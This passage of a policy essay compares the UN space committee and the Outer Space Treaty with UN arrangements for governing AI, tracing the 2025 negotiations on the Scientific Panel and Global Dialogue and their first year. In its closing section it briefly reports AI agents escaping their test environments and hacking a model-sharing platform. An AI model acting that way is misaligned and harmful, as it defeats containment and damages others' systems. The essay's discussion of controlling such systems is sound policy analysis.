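Article VI offers a good reply. Governments could authorise and supervise AI developers as they do satellite companies, and answer to other governments for them. Companies could still take part in the talks. Hausenloy and Dennis cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where DuPont and other chemical makers supplied technical advice, though they also lobbied for more time. A United Nations policy paper on space likewise recommends working with everyone involved while member states keep the lead.

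The reply works for a company that trains a model in a large data centre in its own country. It is weaker once a developer releases a model for anyone to download. A satellite needs a launch, which a government can license or refuse, but people can copy a model across borders at almost no cost.

Some critics also doubt that a bargain between two superpowers can guide the governance of a technology that many countries want, but the comparison holds up better than they suggest. Hausenloy and Dennis found that most of the leading developers were in the United States and Britain, and thought that joint standards from the United States and China would set a powerful precedent. They worried instead that, if so few countries matter, a small group could do the job without the other UN members.

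The 1966 negotiation suggests why other countries might still be useful. Countries that hosted American tracking stations helped defeat the Soviet demand for access to them. Countries that make advanced chips or host data centres could have similar leverage over an AI agreement. Hausenloy and Dennis add that most governments have no stake in any particular AI company's success, which leaves them freer to press for caution.

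### Speed and scope

Treaties often take many years to agree, while a frontier AI model is outdated by the next year. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises a workshop with the advisory body, where participants saw a tension between reaching legitimate international consensus and keeping up with the pace of AI.

Harding's point about short texts is the best answer. A principle such as state responsibility for companies does not go out of date as rockets improve. Governments can also move quickly when they want to. They signed the Outer Space Treaty less than nine months after President Johnson proposed it in 1966. But by then they had been discussing principles for years, and the signing came more than nine years after Sputnik. Detailed rules took far longer, with the debris guidelines arriving only in 2007. The space model might therefore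 give AI some durable principles in time, but it is unlikely to keep technical limits up to date.

Scope is a harder problem. Space is a place, and COPUOS can deal with whatever happens there, but the Royal Society's participants described AI as a set of tools for use in any field. They asked whether a self-driving car crash would count as an AI incident or a transport one. A committee with a mandate for all of AI would overlap with nearly every other part of the UN.

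A standing UN body on AI could narrow its subject to the most powerful models, as Hausenloy and Dennis recommend, and leave cars and medical devices to the bodies that already handle them. It could start without a perfect definition, as COPUOS has worked for more than sixty years without agreeing where space begins. That vagueness has done little harm because satellites fly well above any plausible boundary. But many AI systems would be close to the line between covered and uncovered models, and developers would have a reason to keep theirs just below it.

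### Verification and military value

Inspectors would struggle to check an AI agreement. Hausenloy and Dennis note that tests can reveal some of a model's abilities but cannot prove it safe, and that in 2023 nobody was tracking where specialised AI chips went. Defenders of the space model can answer that the Outer Space Treaty has lasted without inspections in orbit. Training the largest AI models also leaves some physical traces, since it takes a great deal of electricity and hardware from a concentrated supply chain.

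Whether an agreement without inspectors is reassuring depends on how much harm a single violation could do. A few hidden bombs in orbit would not have changed the military balance in 1967. The draft superintelligence treaty, however, is based on the belief that one forbidden system could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. It would therefore require states to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. Someone who shares that belief can take very little from the space treaty, but an agreement without inspectors could still be worth having for someone worried about harms that build up gradually, such as unsafe products or unequal access.

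The military objection is more fundamental. In 1966 the superpowers gave up orbital bombs, which neither depended on, whereas armed forces already use AI and expect more from it. The advisory body warned that AI weapons, unlike nuclear ones, may not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

But an AI agreement on the same pattern would leave existing military uses alone and forbid something that no government depends on yet. The obvious candidate is AI systems that nobody can control. The advisory body said the prospect of such systems might be a reason to create a stronger institution, and in 2023 China's ambassador told the Security Council that risks beyond human control must not occur. In an earlier proposal for an AI agency, Chesterman wanted to prohibit both uncontrollable systems and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The weapons ban would be much harder to get,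 because armies already see uses for such weapons.

Even the first ban would be harder than the one on orbital bombs. Everyone in 1966 knew what a nuclear warhead was, but a government or company close to building a very powerful AI system may sincerely believe it can control the system, and no test yet exists to show whether it is right.

### Whether existing bodies are enough

Some writers think the UN needs no new AI institution. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil (2023) argued that the UN should update its existing framework instead of creating a global agency, because AI raises different problems in different fields. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected governments to need some new institutions but more often to adapt existing ones. A white paper by a group of more than 40 UN bodies also favoured building on the UN's current work. The advisory body found little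 support among governments for an expensive new organisation. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN has since set up both in some form.

These arguments are strong against an agency with inspectors and a large budget, but weaker against a committee like COPUOS, which has no power over anyone. The UN founded COPUOS even though other international bodies were already working on space. The advisory body's own survey of AI found that many UN bodies deal with part of the subject and none with all of it. It also examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

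## The UN's own AI forum compared with the space committee

The UN now has an AI forum open to all 193 member states, but it is not a committee like COPUOS. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and make no rules. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss AI governance. For just under three weeks that spring, the draft resolution had also included the Plenary on AI, a body of states that would have been more like COPUOS.

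### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024, governments committed to the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the UN's broader Pact for the Future. Both ideas came from the UN's advisory body on AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the advisers wanted a panel like those that already assess climate change and atomic radiation.

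The Compact left the details open, including who would choose the experts. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists a first consultation in January 2025, then a "zero draft" and four revisions by mid-July.

Much of the argument was about how much say governments should have. In March the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, asked for government representatives to form a "Plenary Panel" in the same structure as the scientists. It also wanted a separate government track in the Dialogue to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards. The zero draft offered governments a weaker role. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project that followed the drafts, the Secretary-General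 would appoint 20 experts to run the Panel's work, and the Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 to contribute to it.

The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325 on 26 August, without a vote. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities, including "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The United States let the resolution through without asking for a vote, although the UN reported that on the same day it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against.

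### The Plenary on AI

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the Plenary proposed in the draft of 15 May 2025. Like COPUOS, the Plenary would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year to hear the Panel's progress reports and give the experts its views. It would also have chosen the date and place of the next Dialogue and elected half of the 20-member committee that would appoint the experts. The Secretary-General would have picked the other half.

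These powers were modest. The same draft provided for a declaration on AI governance, the one text that governments were meant to agree on, but the Plenary would not have drafted it. The Dialogue's co-chairs would have prepared it through informal consultations, and the General Assembly would have adopted it. However, COPUOS started with a mandate only to study legal problems and went on to draft five treaties. A body of states that already met twice a year could have taken on more work whenever the Assembly asked.

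The Plenary was more likely modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member states meet in a plenary that sets the rules for its scientists. The equivalent panel on biodiversity has the same arrangement, and the Group of 77 had mentioned both panels in March.

The draft of 4 June removed the Plenary. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Panel would instead brief the whole General Assembly once a year, and the Secretary-General would propose 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint. In their *Letter from the co-facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) referred to "areas of divergence" and asked delegations for flexibility.

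The best evidence on who objected comes from Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that his side wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, while the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Those countries worried that political pressure would compromise the science.

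Oweke does not mention the Plenary by name or say which governments objected, and he was on the other side of the argument. But a body of states that heard and commented on the Panel's reports was the sort of channel he describes. The two blocs' positions fit his account too. The European Union said in August that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The Group of 77 and China said they could not support the June draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The Plenary was most likely a concession to developing countries that richer ones refused to accept.

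Governments lost a regular meeting of their own but kept their say over appointments. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, complained that the June process was more "state-centric" than the one it replaced, because it dropped the independent committee and gave the Assembly the final word.

### Military AI and the shrinking declaration

The limit to non-military AI also changed in nearly every draft, as did the text that governments were supposed to agree on before the Assembly reviews the Compact in 2027.

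| Text | Military AI | What governments would agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | No limit reported | A declaration, for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | Describes the Compact's commitments as non-military | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review |
| 24 June | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | The resolution, Panel and Dialogue "are limited to" the non-military domain | A negotiated declaration |
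| 26 August (adopted) | Same limit as in July | "Common understandings" |

The UN draft of 4 June mentioned the exclusion of military uses only when describing an earlier agreement, but the resolution applies it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The exclusion is in the preamble, and the resolution does not define "military purposes". Global Partners Digital warned in June that such a limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. Most powerful general-purpose models have both. The Panel can presumably study how an AI agent breaks into a computer network, but not how an army would use the same agent.

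The Dialogue's stated scope excludes battlefield AI. The boundary between civilian and military topics is vaguer at COPUOS, where delegates sometimes bring up wars.

The promised text became weaker in the final weeks. The UN draft of 17 July called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put that draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would go forward unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A government presumably did object, because the resolution adopted in August replaced the negotiations with "consultations" and the declaration with "common understandings".

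### The first year

The American position hardened when the Assembly came to appoint the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a large state-owned bank. The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

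The Panel elected Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as co-chairs. They briefed the General Assembly in June, and the Panel released a preliminary report in July, in time for the Dialogue's first full session. According to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the EU told that session that the preliminary findings had already made an important contribution.

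The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they found four areas of emerging convergence. One was that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Few governments would dispute either point. The co-chairs also gave particular attention to protecting children, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) from NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University.

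The co-chairs reported that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so the 2025 disagreement over what kind of body the UN should have was still unresolved.

Later that month, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most capable AI systems. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same account describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, despite their disagreement about the UN's role.

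On 16 October the Assembly's president named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) argues that their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must get governments to agree on the "common understandings". These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

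### The three arrangements side by side

| Feature | COPUOS | Plenary on AI (May 2025 draft) | Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Assembly resolution | Assembly resolution | Assembly resolution |
| Members | 110 states | States | Panel: 40 experts. Dialogue: all states, plus companies and others |
| Frequency | One session a year, plus one for each subcommittee | Twice a year | Dialogue: up to two days a year. Panel: a yearly report and up to two Assembly briefings |
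| Decision rule | Consensus | Unclear; by default, a majority vote | Dialogue: none for the co-chairs' summary. Panel: sets its own |
| Scientific arm | Subcommittee of state delegates | Separate expert Panel reporting to it | The Panel |
| Legal arm | Legal Subcommittee | None listed | None |
| Secretariat | UNOOSA, a dedicated office | Staff from several UN bodies | Staff from across the UN, within existing resources |
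| Drafting treaties | Yes, for states to ratify | Not among its tasks | No |
| Military scope | "Peaceful uses", never defined | No limit reported | Non-military only |

The Panel, the Dialogue and COPUOS all have the same legal basis, so the Assembly could legally create a committee on AI with another resolution. The Panel and the Dialogue are less permanent than COPUOS is today because the Assembly can reconsider them in 2027, though COPUOS also needed the Assembly to renew it in 1961.

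The Dialogue has wider membership than COPUOS but far less meeting time. COPUOS and its subcommittees planned 28 working days of meetings in 2026, while the Dialogue had two. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. That would have left little time for governments to answer one another, let alone negotiate a text.

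The decision rule matters most when a powerful state objects. In June 2026 the United States refused to join consensus on wording that would have let the COPUOS chair summarise the debates himself. The Dialogue's co-chairs did not need consensus to write their summary that summer, because resolution 79/325 gives them the job. Governments do have to agree on the "common understandings", but the resolution does not say how. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States could block or weaken the text, and if they do not, they may produce understandings that the leading AI power rejects.

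On the scientific side, the Panel has more freedom than the COPUOS subcommittee. Its experts serve in a personal capacity, so no government can block their report over a phrase, as the United States blocked the subcommittee's report in February 2026. But the experts had to write their own working rules, whereas governments set the rules for the climate and biodiversity panels. Britain urged the experts in February to publish their rules. Oweke also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

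The new structure has no legal arm, so nobody in it is responsible for turning principles into rules. A government could propose at the Dialogue that states be answerable for their AI companies, as the Outer Space Treaty makes them answerable for satellite operators, but there is no group to draft such a rule.

The AI forum also has no office of its own like UNOOSA. Oweke explains that governments did not want to give the work to the UN's technology office alone, and that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds. The resolution invites voluntary contributions, including from companies, and requires that these be public. Disclosure helps, but relying on the technology industry's money would still be awkward for a panel meant to be independent of it.

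### The case for each

A looser forum suits a subject that changes quickly and that companies know best. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in Geneva. The Panel can also work fast. By September 2026 it had published a brief on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a full assessment, partly because governments review its drafts and approve the summaries. Giving a committee of states a role in the Panel's work could have caused some of the same delay.

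Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the arrangement "mostly powerless" but says it could set important global agendas. COPUOS also has little power, but it has the advantage that the same states meet repeatedly and can amend the texts they discuss. Brazil and other developing countries used this to change the Outer Space Treaty in 1966. Small countries can speak at the Dialogue, but they have no comparable text to amend. The Group of 77 made a similar point in March 2025, asking for continuity and warning that moving the yearly meeting around would make it harder for developing countries to participate.

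Supporters of a committee also worry that governments will ignore scientists they have no contact with. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), written during the negotiations, recommended a council of 40 member states alongside the experts. Opponents could point to Iran, which said governments must keep firm authority over the choice of experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue*. A council that shared this view would have damaged the Panel's credibility more than it helped its influence.

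A committee of states is compatible with independent science. The Plenary was easy to criticize because most of its tasks concerned the Panel. A committee that negotiated principles and had no role in choosing or supervising the experts would avoid that objection. The Dialogue could continue alongside it as the forum where companies and civil society give their views.

American opposition would be harder to avoid. Dropping the Plenary did not win lasting American support for the weaker arrangement, so a stronger one would probably meet more resistance. The February 2026 vote suggests that the Assembly might have enough votes to create a committee anyway. It had enough votes in 1958 too, but the Soviet Union stayed away from the space committee it created.
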